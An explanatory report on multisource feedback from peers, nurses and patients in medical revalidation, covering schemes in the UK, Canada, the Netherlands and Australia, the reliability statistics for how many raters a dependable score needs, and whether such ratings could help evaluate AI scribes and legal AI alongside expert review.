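# Multisource feedback from nurses, patients and colleagues as a model for evaluating AI

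## What multisource feedback is and how a round is run

Multisource feedback, or 360-degree assessment, is a way of judging how well someone does a job by giving structured questionnaires to several groups of people who deal with them at work. In medicine the groups are usually the doctor's peers (other doctors), co-workers (nurses, therapists, secretaries and other non-physicians) and patients. The doctor normally fills in a questionnaire too, for comparison. Patients and nurses now also deal with AI systems, such as scribes that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Clients and judges read documents that legal AI has helped to write. All these people could rate the systems much as patients and nurses rate doctors. Whether this would be worth the effort depends on whether they notice failures that the systems' usual expert reviewers miss.

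### Origins

Histories of multisource feedback usually begin outside medicine. Around 1930 the German military psychologist Johann Baptist Rieffert developed a method for selecting officer candidates, and in the early 1970s the American industrial psychologist Clark L. Wilson built a feedback survey for training managers. Many companies adopted the idea, and most use the results to help employees develop. Some also use them to decide pay and promotion, which is more contentious because an unfair rater can then damage an employee's career.

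Salmon and Pugsley (2017), in *The mini-PAT as a multi-source feedback tool for trainees*, trace multisource feedback in medicine to Canada and the United States. The public there wanted doctors to answer to patients, and the profession had come to accept that tests of medical expertise left out communication, professionalism and dealings with other people. In the landmark 1993 study, Ramsey and colleagues showed that internal medicine physicians could feasibly collect ratings from their peers on clinical practice, communication and humanistic qualities. They also found that a doctor's examination marks did not predict how peers rated the doctor's communication or personal relationships. This was a good early argument for the method, because it suggested that peer ratings gave information that exams did not. In the same year, members of the group published a second study that used hospital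 nurses as raters. By the end of the decade, Alberta's medical regulator owned a set of such questionnaires, which Dutch researchers later translated.

### Where doctors use it now

Every doctor in the UK's two-year foundation programme, the first training after medical school, goes through multisource feedback. The UK Foundation Programme (2026) requires a satisfactory result each year on the "Team Assessment of Behaviour", a form on which colleagues state whether they have any concern about the doctor. Patients do not take part. The programme piloted formal patient feedback, judged that it had limited value and placed a considerable burden on the doctors, and left it out of the assessment that decides who progresses.

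Later in their careers, UK doctors keep their licence through revalidation, which requires feedback from colleagues and patients once in each five-year cycle, according to NHS England's *Colleague and patient feedback*. Under the *Guidance on supporting information for revalidation guide* from the General Medical Council (GMC), the UK regulator, the colleagues must include people who are not doctors, and doctors should use validated, independently administered questionnaires wherever possible. The GMC is more flexible about patient feedback and accepts interviews, focus groups, comment cards or an app in place of a questionnaire. It relaxed this requirement in 2020, when it announced that doctors who did not find a structured questionnaire useful no longer had to use one, as reported in NHS Education for Scotland's *GMC guidance on Supporting Info for revalidation* (2020).

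Canada's national programme, MCC 360, had more than 8,000 participants between 2018 and 2025 and then closed. The Medical Council of Canada attributed the closure to its strategic priorities, and its chief executive said that the programme's value had never been in question (*MCC 360 program ends; to be re-launched in Alberta as MSF360*, 2025). The College of Physicians & Surgeons of Alberta (CPSA), the regulator whose questionnaires the Dutch had borrowed, acquired the intellectual property and reintroduced the programme in April 2026 (*MSF360*, 2026). Alberta doctors can volunteer, and those the CPSA selects, partly at random, have to take part. The CPSA promises that participation is confidential and separate from complaints and discipline (*What is MSF360?*).

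Dutch specialists re-register every five years, and since 2020 they have had to show that they took part in an evaluation of their individual performance. Multisource feedback is one way to meet this rule, although the rule does not mention it by name. The doctors' federation KNMG told specialists that the registration body checks only whether they took part and never sees what the evaluation contained. A minister's written answer to parliament, Tweede Kamer (2011), gave a provisional figure of 44% of specialists taking part in some form of individual evaluation in 2010. The College Geneeskundige Specialismen, which writes the re-registration rules, began reviewing them in 2025. According to its *Jaarverslag 2025*, its committee was to make its first proposals in 2026, on the assumption that the system needs no fundamental change.

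In Australia, multisource feedback is one of several activities that count towards a doctor's required professional development. The Medical Board of Australia's *What do I need to do?* sets 50 hours a year, 25 of them for reviewing performance and measuring outcomes, and lets doctors choose most of their activities. An August guide in InSight+ (2026) still counts patient experience surveys and workplace appraisals towards the total. Some doctors have less choice. Narayanan, Farmer and Greco (2018), in *Multisource feedback as part of the Medical Board of Australia’s Professional Performance*, analysed ratings of around 2,000 doctors, many of them trainees whose colleges or training organisations required them to take part.

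Outside the foundation programme, these schemes mostly require a doctor to collect feedback and think about it, and they set no pass mark. A hospital that wanted ratings to catch a faulty AI system would need more from the method than most organisations now using it do.

### One round, step by step

The Dutch hospital system is a useful example because its designers published the forms, the scores and the gaps in the answers. Overeem, Wollersheim and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of physicians' professional performance*, studied 146 doctors from surgical and medical specialties in 26 non-academic hospitals between September 2008 and July 2010. All had volunteered their data, so the sample probably leans towards doctors who were fairly confident in their work.

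An independent web service runs the round. It e-mails the doctor, who fills in a self-evaluation and nominates up to eight peers and eight co-workers. The service writes to the nominees, who answer through a password-protected site, and after two weeks it reminds those who have not replied. Separate research has examined whether doctors nominate their friends.

For the patient ratings, the receptionist at the doctor's outpatient clinic hands a paper form to consecutive patients and explains that their answers are anonymous. Each patient fills in the form after the consultation and posts it in a sealed box. Taking patients in order stops anyone from choosing only the satisfied ones, although Overeem and colleagues could not check that every clinic did this. Anonymity is useful among staff too. The review *Optimising feedback provision and literacy in medical training* (Ng, Goh and colleagues,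 2026) recommends anonymised and multisource feedback where people hold back because they fear giving offence or rank below the person they are judging. A nurse rating an AI system might also want anonymity, because the manager who bought it could take offence.

The forms consist of statements about the doctor, which raters mark on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (completely agree). Raters can also choose "unable to evaluate" for any statement. Two open questions follow, one about the doctor's strengths and one asking for concrete suggestions for improvement. The average peer rating was 8.37 out of 9, and Overeem and colleagues wonder whether scores cluster near the top of the scale partly because nearly all the statements are favourable.

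Other schemes define their scales differently. British trainees in child and adolescent psychiatry send a form called the mini-PAT to 8 to 12 co-workers twice a year. Raters use a six-point scale, on which a 4 means that the trainee meets the standard expected at that stage. Salmon and Pugsley point out that raters who are not doctors may not know what that standard is. Still, a score tied to a standard shows whether the rater thinks the trainee meets it, which a 7 on an agreement scale does not. Anyone designing a form for an AI system would also have to choose between these two kinds of scale, and a standard would be harder to apply because few nurses or patients have a settled idea of what to expect from such a system.

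When the answers are in, the service sends an electronic report to the doctor and a mentor. The report shows the results from peers, co-workers and patients in graphs and detailed figures, together with the doctor's self-evaluation, and ends with the free-text comments. The mentor is a trained colleague from a different specialty in the same hospital. The two meet in person, and the mentor helps the doctor interpret the ratings and look critically at their own performance. The process also includes a reflective portfolio. In Alberta's version, a one-hour telephone call with a trained physician replaces the meeting.

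On average, 6.5 peers, 6.7 co-workers and 15 patients rated each Dutch doctor in the study. Overeem and colleagues calculated that a dependable score needs somewhat fewer: five peers, five co-workers and 11 patients. In total, 864 peers, 894 co-workers and about 1,900 patients gave ratings (the patient total is 1,960 in the abstract and 1,890 in the results section).

### What each group judges

Each group has its own questionnaire. The researchers translated the Alberta forms and asked 15 doctors, 10 co-workers and 10 patients whether each statement was relevant and clear. They cut 20 questions about the running of the practice, such as how the clinic's staff performed, because another Dutch system already covered them and the aim was to measure the doctor. A doctor's performance is fairly easy to separate from the practice's, but an AI scribe's is much harder to isolate, since a patient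 unhappy with a note may be unhappy with the software, the doctor who signed it or the visit as a whole.

| Rater group | Statements | Examples of what the group judges | Average share of missing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | 33 | makes the correct diagnosis; selects suitable treatments and tests; recognises own limitations; keeps good medical records | 19.3% |
| Co-workers | 22 | respects co-workers' knowledge and skills; is accessible for communication about patients; shows compassion to families; responds well in emergencies | 10% |
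| Patients | 18 | explains the illness clearly; spends enough time; says what to do if the problem does not improve; keeps other caregivers informed | 17.7% |

The forms overlap in places. Peers and co-workers both judge how the doctor handles emergencies, and co-workers and patients both judge compassion. But only peers say whether the diagnosis was right, and only patients say whether anyone told them what to do if they didn't get better. Peers also answer a summary question about whether they would recommend the doctor to a member of their own family.

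Overeem and colleagues examined how much separate information each form yields by running a principal components analysis, which finds sets of statements whose scores rise and fall together. Peers' answers fell into six sets, including clinical performance, collaboration and emergency medicine. Co-workers' answers fell into three. Patients' answers formed a single set, which accounted for 60% of the variation in their scores. A patient's 18 marks therefore amount to something close to one judgement of how well the doctor treated them as a person, and a reader has to use the comments to find out which part of the visit went wrong.

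The last column of the table, which shows how often raters gave no verdict, matters as much as the scores. Going by the averages, a typical peer gave no verdict on about six of the 33 statements, a co-worker on about two of 22 and a patient on about three of 18. The rates varied widely between statements. Only 4% of co-workers skipped the one about collaboration with physicians, while 38.9% of peers could not judge whether a colleague took an adequate part in research. After a pilot with 45 doctors, the researchers had already removed any statement that more than 40% of raters were unable to evaluate.

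Australian figures suggest that how often raters leave answers blank depends largely on whether the questions suit them. Narayanan and colleagues found that Australian patients left only 0.43% of answers blank on a form about things every patient had just experienced, such as the greeting, the doctor's listening and the reassurance. The Dutch patient form has statements about medicines, permission for examinations and contact with other caregivers, and many visits involve none of these. The Australian scheme gave all colleagues the same form, and those who were not doctors left more answers blank. They skipped the item on clinical ability 15.7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for doctors. Dutch co-workers, who had their own form with no questions about diagnosis, answered more fully than Dutch peers did.

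A blank is also ambiguous, because the rater may never have seen the behaviour or may have seen it and preferred not to say. Overeem and colleagues raise the second possibility and leave it for later work. The distinction would matter a good deal for AI. If several nurses left blank a statement about an AI scribe's accuracy, they might not be checking its notes, or they might not want to complain about them.

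### The doctor's own rating

In the Dutch study, doctors' ratings of their own work did not predict how others rated it. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, self-ratings correlated at 0.06 with peers' ratings, 0.08 with co-workers' and 0.07 with patients', none of which is distinguishable from zero.

The other groups agreed modestly with one another. Ratings from peers and co-workers correlated at 0.35, those from co-workers and patients at 0.22, and those from peers and patients at 0.21. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation that two groups have in common, which is about 12% for peers and co-workers and under 5% for either group with patients. The low figures are compatible with patients seeing a different side of the doctor, and the forms do direct them to one, but they don't prove it. Averages over a handful of raters contain a lot of chance variation,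 which lowers correlations even when two groups are looking at the same thing.

In Australia, by contrast, Narayanan and colleagues found weak but positive correlations between doctors' own scores and the scores they received. Doctors rated themselves about 10% lower than their patients did and 12% lower than their colleagues did. The Dutch doctors used a self-evaluation form within a voluntary hospital scheme, while most of the Australians were trainees, who may well be harder on themselves. An older study by Violato and Lockyer, described by Salmon and Pugsley, shows how self-ratings can fail to correlate with other people's ratings. Psychiatrists whom peers placed in the bottom quarter thought they were average, and those in the top quarter underrated themselves. In both countries, doctors' self-ratings are a poor substitute for asking other people. The nearest equivalent for an AI system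 is probably its developer's own testing, and the analogy, though loose, gives some reason to want outside evaluation there too.

### The contrast with expert review of AI

Developers and buyers of clinical and legal AI usually get that outside view from experts. They give a sample of outputs, such as drafted notes, answers to patients' messages or legal memoranda, to doctors or lawyers who took no part in the encounter. These reviewers score each output against set criteria such as accuracy, completeness and potential for harm, often without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it.

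Expert review in this sense has advantages over a patient questionnaire. The reviewers know what a correct answer looks like. They can also apply one standard to hundreds of outputs and compare two systems on identical cases, which no patient can do. The Dutch forms reflect this difference in expertise, since they don't ask patients to rate whether the diagnosis was right. A patient who receives a clear, courteous but wrong answer may well give it a 9.

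Reviewers who work from a record lack whatever it left out. An expert completing the three Dutch questionnaires from a transcript of the consultation would have little trouble rating the choice of tests and the clarity of the explanation. But the transcript would not show whether the nurse could reach the doctor that afternoon, whether the other caregivers ever heard about the new treatment, or whether the patient had enough time. With an AI scribe, a sentence that the microphone misses is absent from both the transcript and the note, so a reviewer who compares the two will find that they agree. The patient who spoke the sentence could notice the omission if somebody showed them the note.

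The question is whether people inside the encounter see failures that such reviewers cannot. With doctors, Ramsey and colleagues found an encouraging sign in 1993, when exam marks did not predict what peers reported about communication. With AI, patients, nurses, clients or judges have to notice a failure and record it on the form, as well as being well placed to see it. A nurse who ticks "unable to evaluate" has not reported the failure, and neither has a patient who gives a 9 to be polite.

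## How many raters a dependable score needs

One nurse's rating of a doctor depends partly on the nurse, because some nurses rarely give a 9 and others give one to nearly everybody. The occasion matters too, because a nurse who worked one bad night shift with the doctor has seen something different from a colleague who worked a quiet afternoon. Hurried answers and misread questions add noise. Only part of the score reflects a real difference between this doctor and others, and asking several people is meant to make that part larger.

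### From one rater to many

Reliability theory puts numbers on this by splitting up the variance of the scores, which is a measure of how widely they spread. Suppose a different set of colleagues rates each of several hundred doctors. Call the variance that comes from real differences between the doctors T, and the variance that comes from everything else (severity, occasion and noise) E. The single-rater reliability, r, is the doctors' share of the total:

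r = T / (T + E)

Averaging the scores of n raters leaves T as it was, since they are all rating the same doctor. It shrinks E to E/n, because harsh and generous raters partly cancel each other out. The reliability coefficient of the average, R, is therefore T / (T + E/n), and a little algebra turns that into what psychologists call the Spearman–Brown formula:

R = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

If a single rater's score has a reliability (r) of 0.175, the average of four raters' scores has a reliability of 0.46, rising to 0.70 with 11 raters and 0.90 with 44. At the common minimum of 0.70, the average scores from two panels of the same size rating the same doctors would correlate at about 0.70. Many doctors near the middle would still rank differently from one panel to the other.

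A reliability of 0.70 requires about 2.33 times E/T raters, where E/T is the ratio of noise to real differences between doctors. A panel can therefore be unreliable because the raters are erratic or because the doctors are much alike, and the second reason will matter for AI.

The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If five nurses on a ward share a grudge against a doctor, or have discussed the doctor with each other, their errors run in the same direction and don't cancel, so their average is less dependable than that of five independent raters.

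### Agreement between questions and agreement between raters

Studies of feedback questionnaires often highlight a different statistic, Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency, or how closely one rater's answers to the various questions go together. In the Dutch hospital study, Overeem and colleagues found alphas of 0.95 for peers, 0.95 for co-workers and 0.94 for patients. These figures don't show that a handful of raters is enough, because alpha doesn't measure whether raters agree with each other. If one nurse gives a doctor 4s all the way down the form and another gives all 9s, each nurse's consistency pushes alpha up, even though they disagree widely about the doctor.

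Alpha also rises with the length of the form, following roughly the same formula as before, with questions in place of raters. The Dutch analysis kept 30 statements for peers, which is enough for an alpha of 0.95 even if the answers to each pair of statements correlate at only 0.39 on average. *Multisource feedback to assess pediatric practice*, a systematic review, includes a 2004 Canadian study of a form with an alpha of 0.98. For the same form, the coefficient that counts disagreement between raters as error was 0.83, with an average of 7.6 colleagues per doctor.

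A third kind of agreement is between a rater's earlier and later answers. *GMC Multi-Source Feedback Study* (Campbell, Hill and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial the GMC commissioned of its own patient and colleague questionnaires. The trial collected forms from 30,333 patients and 17,012 colleagues of 1,065 doctors. Some raters filled in the form again about two weeks later, and their overall scores agreed closely with their first ones, at 0.83 for patients and 0.85 for colleagues.

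Different patients of the same doctor agreed far less. The trial's figures imply a single-rater reliability of about 0.06 for patients. Together, the two results suggest that roughly 6% of the variation in a single patient's score came from the doctor and roughly 17% changed within a fortnight. The remaining three-quarters or so was stable but came from the patient or that patient's visit. Asking the same patient twice would reduce only the 17%, whereas asking more patients would also average out the three-quarters.

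### The numbers for doctors

The best-known figure comes from the 1993 study by Ramsey and colleagues, in which, according to Salmon and Pugsley, it took 11 peer ratings to reach a coefficient of 0.7. A 1996 follow-up by Ramsey and colleagues in a variety of clinical settings gave a figure of 10 to 11. Wenrich and colleagues (1993), in *Ratings of the Performances of Practicing Internists by Hospital-Based Registered Nurses*, collected 1,877 forms on 232 doctors, an average of eight per doctor, and estimated that a reliable assessment of a doctor's communication and humanistic qualities takes about 10 to 15 nurses.

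Working backwards through the formula gives the single-rater reliability that each recommendation implies. The table uses an assumed target of 0.70 throughout, although the nurse study's threshold is not given in its abstract.

| Raters | Number recommended | Implied single-rater reliability |
|---|---|---|
| US peers, 1993 | 11 | 0.175 |
| US nurses, 1993 | 10–15 | 0.13–0.19 |
| Dutch peers, 2012 | 5 | 0.32 |
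| Dutch co-workers, 2012 | 5 | 0.32 |
| Dutch patients, 2012 | 11 | 0.175 |
| UK colleagues, 2012 | 15 | 0.13 |
| UK patients, 2012 | 34 | 0.06 |

In both countries that surveyed patients, the recommended number of patients was more than double the number of colleagues. This makes sense because a colleague has usually watched the doctor many times, while a patient may have seen the doctor for only ten minutes.

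Earlier British work on the GMC questionnaires set targets of 22 patients and eight colleagues. Campbell et al. raised them to 34 and 15, attributing the increase to ordinary working settings, untrained raters and a more conservative analysis. By their estimates, the earlier targets would give reliability coefficients of only about 0.60 for patients and 0.55 for colleagues.

Larger panels are also harder to fill. Doctors in the trial could hand forms to up to 45 patients and nominate up to 20 colleagues. Of the 922 doctors with any patient feedback, 532 got at least 35 forms back. Of the 1,057 with colleague feedback, 804 got at least 15. Even the old target of 22 patients took a median of 49 days to reach, compared with eight days for eight colleagues.

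The Dutch figures are the odd ones out. Overeem and colleagues suggest that Dutch teams may be smaller and work more closely together, which would give colleagues more chances to observe each other. That is possible, but the variances they published point to another explanation. For peers, the variance from real differences was 0.06 and the residual variance was 0.42, which makes the single-rater reliability 0.125, well short of 0.32. Entering the published variances in the formula gives these results:

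| Dutch rater group | Single-rater reliability | Coefficient with the recommended number | Raters for 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | 0.125 | 0.42 with 5 | 17 |
| Co-workers | 0.26 | 0.64 with 5 | 7 |
| Patients | 0.08 | 0.49 with 11 | 27 |

The discrepancy arises because the researchers assumed that the ratio of sample size to reliability stays roughly constant, instead of using the Spearman–Brown formula. Under that assumption, a panel with 70% of the reliability needs about 70% of the raters. They don't say which reliability they started from, but it appears to be alpha. Dividing the average number of raters per doctor (6.5 peers, 6.7 co-workers and 15 patients) by an alpha of about 0.95 and multiplying by 0.70 gives 4.8, 4.9 and 11.1, which round to the published recommendations. If this reconstruction is right, the recommendation of five peers depends on how consistently each peer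 filled in the form, and hardly at all on whether peers agreed.

Seven co-workers and 27 patients would also be closer to the earlier Canadian work that Overeem and colleagues cite, which called for eight peers, seven co-workers and 25 patients. The figure for peers remains different, perhaps because colleagues saw the Dutch volunteers as unusually alike. A planner should still start from about 10 to 15 colleagues and 25 to 35 patients, and treat the smaller Dutch numbers with suspicion.

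### Ranking doctors and checking them against a standard

Small panels can be enough for the many schemes that only check whether a doctor is above an acceptable standard. A reliability coefficient describes how well scores separate doctors from one another, but the useful number for these schemes is the margin of error around the doctor's average. A doctor who is far above the standard needs few raters, even if so few could not reliably rank the doctor against colleagues.

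This explains the low figure from the Sheffield Peer Review Assessment Tool (SPRAT), the British form from which the mini-PAT descends. Archer, Norcini and Davies (2005), in *Use of SPRAT for peer review of paediatricians in training*, studied 112 trainee paediatricians and concluded that 93 of them would have needed only four raters to show that they were satisfactory. With four raters, the 95% margin of error was about half a point on a six-point scale. The junior trainees averaged 4.81. If the standard is 4, as it is on the mini-PAT, a typical trainee's score stays above it even after subtracting the margin of error.

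Ranking the same trainees is harder because their average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.35, and some of that spread was noise. By a rough calculation from the published figures, ranking the junior trainees with four raters would have a reliability coefficient of about 0.58, and reaching 0.70 would take seven raters.

Doctors who score close to the required standard need more raters, as figures from the mini-PAT confirm. Salmon and Pugsley describe a study of 553 foundation doctors in which raters judged everyone against the standard expected at the end of the second year. Eight raters or fewer would have been enough for 74% of second-year doctors but only 53% of first-years, who were more often borderline or below. *Assuring validity of multisource feedback in a national programme* (Archer, McGraw and Davies, 2010) reports a national study of 577 paediatric trainees that turned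 this into a practical rule. Under its rule, a trainee with nine raters and an average of at least 4.3 is satisfactory with statistical confidence.

This also makes the Dutch recommendations look better. With five peers, five co-workers or 11 patients, the margin of error is about 0.6 of a point on the nine-point scale. The Dutch standard was 6.0, far below the usual scores, so Overeem and colleagues found nobody below it. Panels of that size were enough to confirm that the volunteers met the standard, but not to rank them with much confidence.

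### The same calculation for an AI system

Ratings of doctors compare one doctor with another, but a hospital that surveys its staff about an AI scribe has to choose what to compare. It might compare the scribe with a rival product, this month's version with last month's, or the same scribe's performance in the emergency department and the outpatient clinic. The variation between the things being compared becomes T, and other sources of variation have to be held constant or counted in E. A panel that is large enough for one comparison may be far too small for another.

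Rival scribes may well differ less than doctors do, particularly if their makers build on the same few language models. Suppose the real differences between scribes have a quarter of the variance seen among doctors, and so half the standard deviation, while the raters are exactly as noisy as Ramsey's peers. The ratio of noise to real differences then rises from 4.7 to 18.9, single-rater reliability falls from 0.175 to 0.05, and the number of raters needed rises from 11 to 44. With only 11 raters, the coefficient would be 0.37. If the variance were a tenth of that among doctors, 110 raters would be needed.

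The quarter is only an assumption. Products might differ more than doctors do, because doctors have all passed similar exams and scribes have no common test to pass. The hospital could run a pilot in which about 20 people rate each of several products, then estimate T and E directly instead of using the values for doctors.

Forty-four raters is not many for software. A doctor may work closely with only a dozen nurses, while a scribe in 40 hospitals has thousands of users. The trouble is that users at one hospital share a great deal, such as the quality of the microphones, the training they had and the way the scribe connects to the record system. This is the lunch-table problem on a larger scale, and adding raters at the same hospital does nothing to solve it. If S is the variance in a product's scores from site to site, s is the number of sites and N is the total number of raters spread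 evenly across them, the coefficient for comparing products becomes:

R = T / (T + S/s + E/N)

Suppose products differ as much as doctors do, and scores vary as much between sites as between products. One hospital could then survey its entire staff and still not get a coefficient above 0.50. Reaching 0.70 would take a total of 50 raters per product across three hospitals, 21 across five, or 15 across ten. A buyer comparing products would do better to survey a few people in each of many hospitals than many people in its own.

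Testing whether a scribe performs worse at some hospitals than at others requires a separate panel of raters at each hospital. On Ramsey's figures, comparing ten hospitals would take 110 raters, 11 at each. Small clinics might not have enough staff to take part.

A supplier may update its software before an evaluator has gathered enough ratings to compare versions. The GMC trial took a median of seven weeks to gather 22 patient forms for a doctor. Pooling ratings from before and after an update could hide any change in performance. However, the same nurses can rate both versions, so a nurse's consistent harshness cancels out when their scores are compared. The GMC results suggest that much of the variation between raters is stable, so using the same raters could considerably reduce the number needed. This would work better for staff who use the scribe every day than for patients, who may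 meet each version once.

Many hospitals will only want to know whether the scribe is good enough. If they can set a standard that raters understand, they can use the margin of error as the SPRAT studies did. But even a precise average can hide rare, serious errors. If a scribe badly garbles one note in 100 and each rater judges a single note, there is a 64% chance that none of 44 raters sees a garbled one. It takes about 300 raters to have a 95% chance that at least one does, and that rater still has to notice the problem.

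### Reliable scores that measure the wrong thing

T, treated so far as the variance from real differences in quality, also includes variance from anything else that raters of the same doctor or system consistently respond to. If every nurse judges a scribe by how tidy its notes look, the nurses will agree and the coefficient will be high. But the score will measure tidiness, and a wrong drug dose in a tidy note won't affect it.

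*Review of instruments for peer assessment of physicians* (Evans, Elwyn and Edwards, 2004) quotes a warning that high reliability "may distract from concerns about validity", the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Adding raters makes the average more precise, but it doesn't correct a mistaken idea of quality that the raters share.

Testing validity requires some other evidence about the doctor, and the questionnaire studies had little. Campbell and colleagues asked some raters to complete a second questionnaire alongside the GMC questionnaire. Patients' scores correlated at 0.63 with a similar form about the doctor's interpersonal skills and at 0.31 with one about patient enablement, a related but distinct subject. Colleagues' scores correlated at 0.81 with another colleague questionnaire. These results are as hoped, but in each case the same people gave their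 opinion twice, so a colleague with a mistaken view of the doctor would repeat it on the second form.

A stricter statistical test, Rasch analysis, revealed weaknesses that the alphas of 0.87 and 0.94 had not. It raised doubts about the "less than satisfactory" answer option, how well the scales suited the participating doctors, and whether the questions all measured one thing. Overeem and colleagues likewise had no independent standard to compare their scores with, and proposed sending in trained observers or mystery patients.

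Ratings of AI systems may be easier to check in one respect than ratings of doctors. A reviewer can compare an AI scribe's notes with recordings of the consultations, at least for what the microphone caught, and see whether the scribes that nurses rate highly make fewer errors. Nobody can check ratings of a doctor's compassion this way. The comparison still requires dependable reviewers.

### Expert reviewers disagree as well

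*Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from a group led by Google researchers, gives figures on this. A language model wrote three health summaries for each of 31 real people. One used only the person's demographic details and fitness tracker data. Another added predictions from the group's new model, such as whether the person had high blood pressure, and another added the person's actual results where these were available.

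Four board-certified physicians, with nearly 12 years' experience on average, scored all 93 summaries on five criteria without knowing which was which, giving 1,860 ratings on a five-point scale. The researchers calculated the reliability of the four physicians' average score using a statistic that ignores constant differences in severity, so a physician who always marked one point lower than the others would not have reduced it. The last two columns below come from applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the researchers' results.

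| Criterion | Reliability of four physicians' average | Reliability of one physician | Physicians for 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.653 | 0.32 | 5 |
| Context | 0.478 | 0.19 | 11 |
| Harm | 0.416 | 0.15 | 14 |
| Personalisation | 0.387 | 0.14 | 15 |
| Justifiability | −0.088 | none | no estimate |

One physician's score for harm, probably the criterion that matters most to a hospital, was about as dependable as one peer's rating of a colleague. The physicians did not agree at all on whether the summary's reasoning was justifiable. A coefficient falls below zero when the average scores of different summaries are even closer together than random disagreement would make them, and in practice it means zero.

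Narayanswamy and colleagues attribute the low figures to natural variation in medical practice and to each physician's own threshold for what counts as justified. Another possible reason is that one language model wrote all the summaries, so they may not have differed much in quality. A small T lowers the coefficient however careful the reviewers are. Reviewers might agree better on a more varied set of outputs.

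The coefficients also describe single summaries, but a buyer usually wants to compare systems. Noise in the judgement of one summary averages out over many summaries, just as noise in one rater averages out over a panel. The physicians as a group rated the summaries with added predictions higher than the basic ones on all five criteria, including harm, although their preference on justifiability is hard to interpret because the four evidently understood that criterion differently. Expert review can therefore compare two systems with a few noisy reviewers if each reads enough cases, which patients and most nurses can't do.

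Averaging over cases doesn't help when the question is about one case. If a hospital asks one doctor whether a worrying AI summary could have harmed the patient, the answer will depend a good deal on which doctor it asks.

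## Whether ratings identify doctors who are failing

A hospital that uses ratings as a safety check can miss a doctor who is failing or flag one who is not. Sensitivity is the share of failing doctors that the ratings flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound doctors that they wrongly flag. A high reliability coefficient does not rule out either error, because raters who agree closely can all overlook the same fault.

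To measure sensitivity, researchers need a group of doctors already suspected of failing. Most questionnaire studies recruit volunteers, who include few such doctors.

### Doctors whose employers had already raised concerns

*Factors that might undermine the validity of patient and multi-source feedback* (Archer and McAvoy, 2011) studied doctors referred to the National Clinical Assessment Service (NCAS), to which UK employers could refer a doctor whose performance worried them. Each doctor's colleagues and patients filled in established questionnaires. The doctor named some of the colleagues, and the referring body named others.

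Colleagues scored 19 of the doctors, or 28%, as less than satisfactory, which implies that about 68 took part. Counting only the referring body's raters raised the share to 50%. Patients scored one doctor below average. "Average" presumably means a point on the form's scale, since about half of any ordinary group falls below its own average. As a group, the referred doctors scored significantly lower than a comparison group from an earlier study on colleague ratings, but not on patient ratings.

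If every referred doctor was failing, these percentages are sensitivities, and the colleague ratings missed nearly three doctors in four. But a referral shows only that someone suspected a problem. *Findings from clinical performance assessments* gives an idea of how often the suspicion is right. In it, NHS Resolution, the health service body that now does the NCAS's work, reviewed 102 in-depth assessments of doctors, dentists and pharmacists from 2013 to 2020. In each assessment, at least two trained assessors from the practitioner's own specialty read a random sample of records, watched the practitioner at work and discussed cases. The assessors judged 63% of the practitioners to be below the expected level and 37% to be at it.

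The figures in the last column are based on the assumptions that the same 63% applied to Archer and McAvoy's doctors and that every doctor with a poor score really was failing. They are upper limits because the second assumption is as favorable to the ratings as possible.

| Whose ratings count | Referred doctors with a poor score | Sensitivity if all were failing | Highest possible sensitivity if 63% were failing |
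|---|---|---|---|
| All colleagues | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| Colleagues named by the referring body | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Patients | about 1% | about 1% | about 2% |

Even on generous assumptions, the full panel of colleagues missed more than half of the failing doctors. The figure for the referring body's raters looks much better, but it is hard to interpret. An employer that has just referred a doctor knows which colleagues are unhappy, and may have named the people whose complaints led to the referral. Their low scores would then add no independent evidence. The doctors had a strong incentive to name people who liked them. Archer and McAvoy found that the background information they had on raters did not explain the gap between the two sets of raters.

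Patients' inability to judge a diagnosis probably doesn't fully explain their result. The assessors in NHS Resolution's review found many faults that patients rarely see, rating 76% of practitioners poor or inconsistent at record keeping and 64% at assessing the patient's condition. But they also rated 49% poor or inconsistent at communication and partnership with patients, which patients experience directly. If the doctors in the earlier study had these faults at anything like the same rates, dozens of them were communicating badly with patients who gave them good scores.

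The NCAS's successor redesigned its service after a review announced in NHS Resolution's *Changes to Practitioner Performance Advice assessments* (2019). NHS Resolution's guide for employers, *Practitioner Performance Advice*, says that clinical assessments no longer use patient feedback and that the use of multisource feedback is under review. It explains that the old process added time and paperwork to produce information that was not always relevant to the referral. Specialists now review records, observe the doctor directly and discuss cases. An organisation whose job is to judge doctors in difficulty therefore chose expert review when it had to cut time and paperwork, although its experts also watch the doctor at work, which reviewers of AI transcripts do not.

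### Doctors whom nobody has referred

Archer and McAvoy's sample of referred doctors can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate, because that requires doctors known to be sound. It also can't show how well ratings would identify failing doctors whom nobody suspects. The referred doctors' problems were visible enough for an employer to act on, so colleagues probably found them easier to spot than most. Sensitivity could well be lower among unsuspected doctors, whom a hospital would most like a survey to find.

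The GMC's trial of its questionnaires covered a more ordinary population. Fewer than 1% of patients' or colleagues' answers to the main questions were less than satisfactory, so Campbell's team looked instead for doctors whose scores were statistically low outliers. On overall scores, 18 doctors were outliers in colleagues' ratings only, 14 in patients' ratings only, and one in both. If the two lists were unrelated, the expected overlap would be less than one doctor. Patients and colleagues may have noticed different faults, or many of the outliers may have been unlucky in their raters. Nobody assessed the 33 doctors independently, so either explanation is possible.

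Looking at single questions flags many more doctors. Of the 804 doctors with at least 15 colleague forms, 150 (19%) were low outliers on at least one of 18 questions. Campbell and colleagues suggested advising a doctor who falls two standard deviations below the mean on any question, and strongly encouraging action and further testing at three. These rules compare doctors with each other, so some doctor is always at the bottom, even in a hospital where everyone is competent. They are reasonable for deciding whom to talk to first, but not for determining whether anyone is failing.

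A more direct test comes from the records of 1,646 foundation doctors in one UK training region between 2005 and 2009. Educational supervisors had identified 92 of them as being in difficulty because of their health, conduct or performance. Their average scores on the mini-PAT, the colleague questionnaire, did not differ detectably from those of the other trainees. They scored lower on two other assessments, one in which an assessor watches the trainee with a patient and one in which the assessor and trainee discuss a case, but the differences were too small to be useful for screening. When the workplace assessments were combined, a randomly chosen trainee in difficulty scored worse than a randomly chosen other trainee about 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

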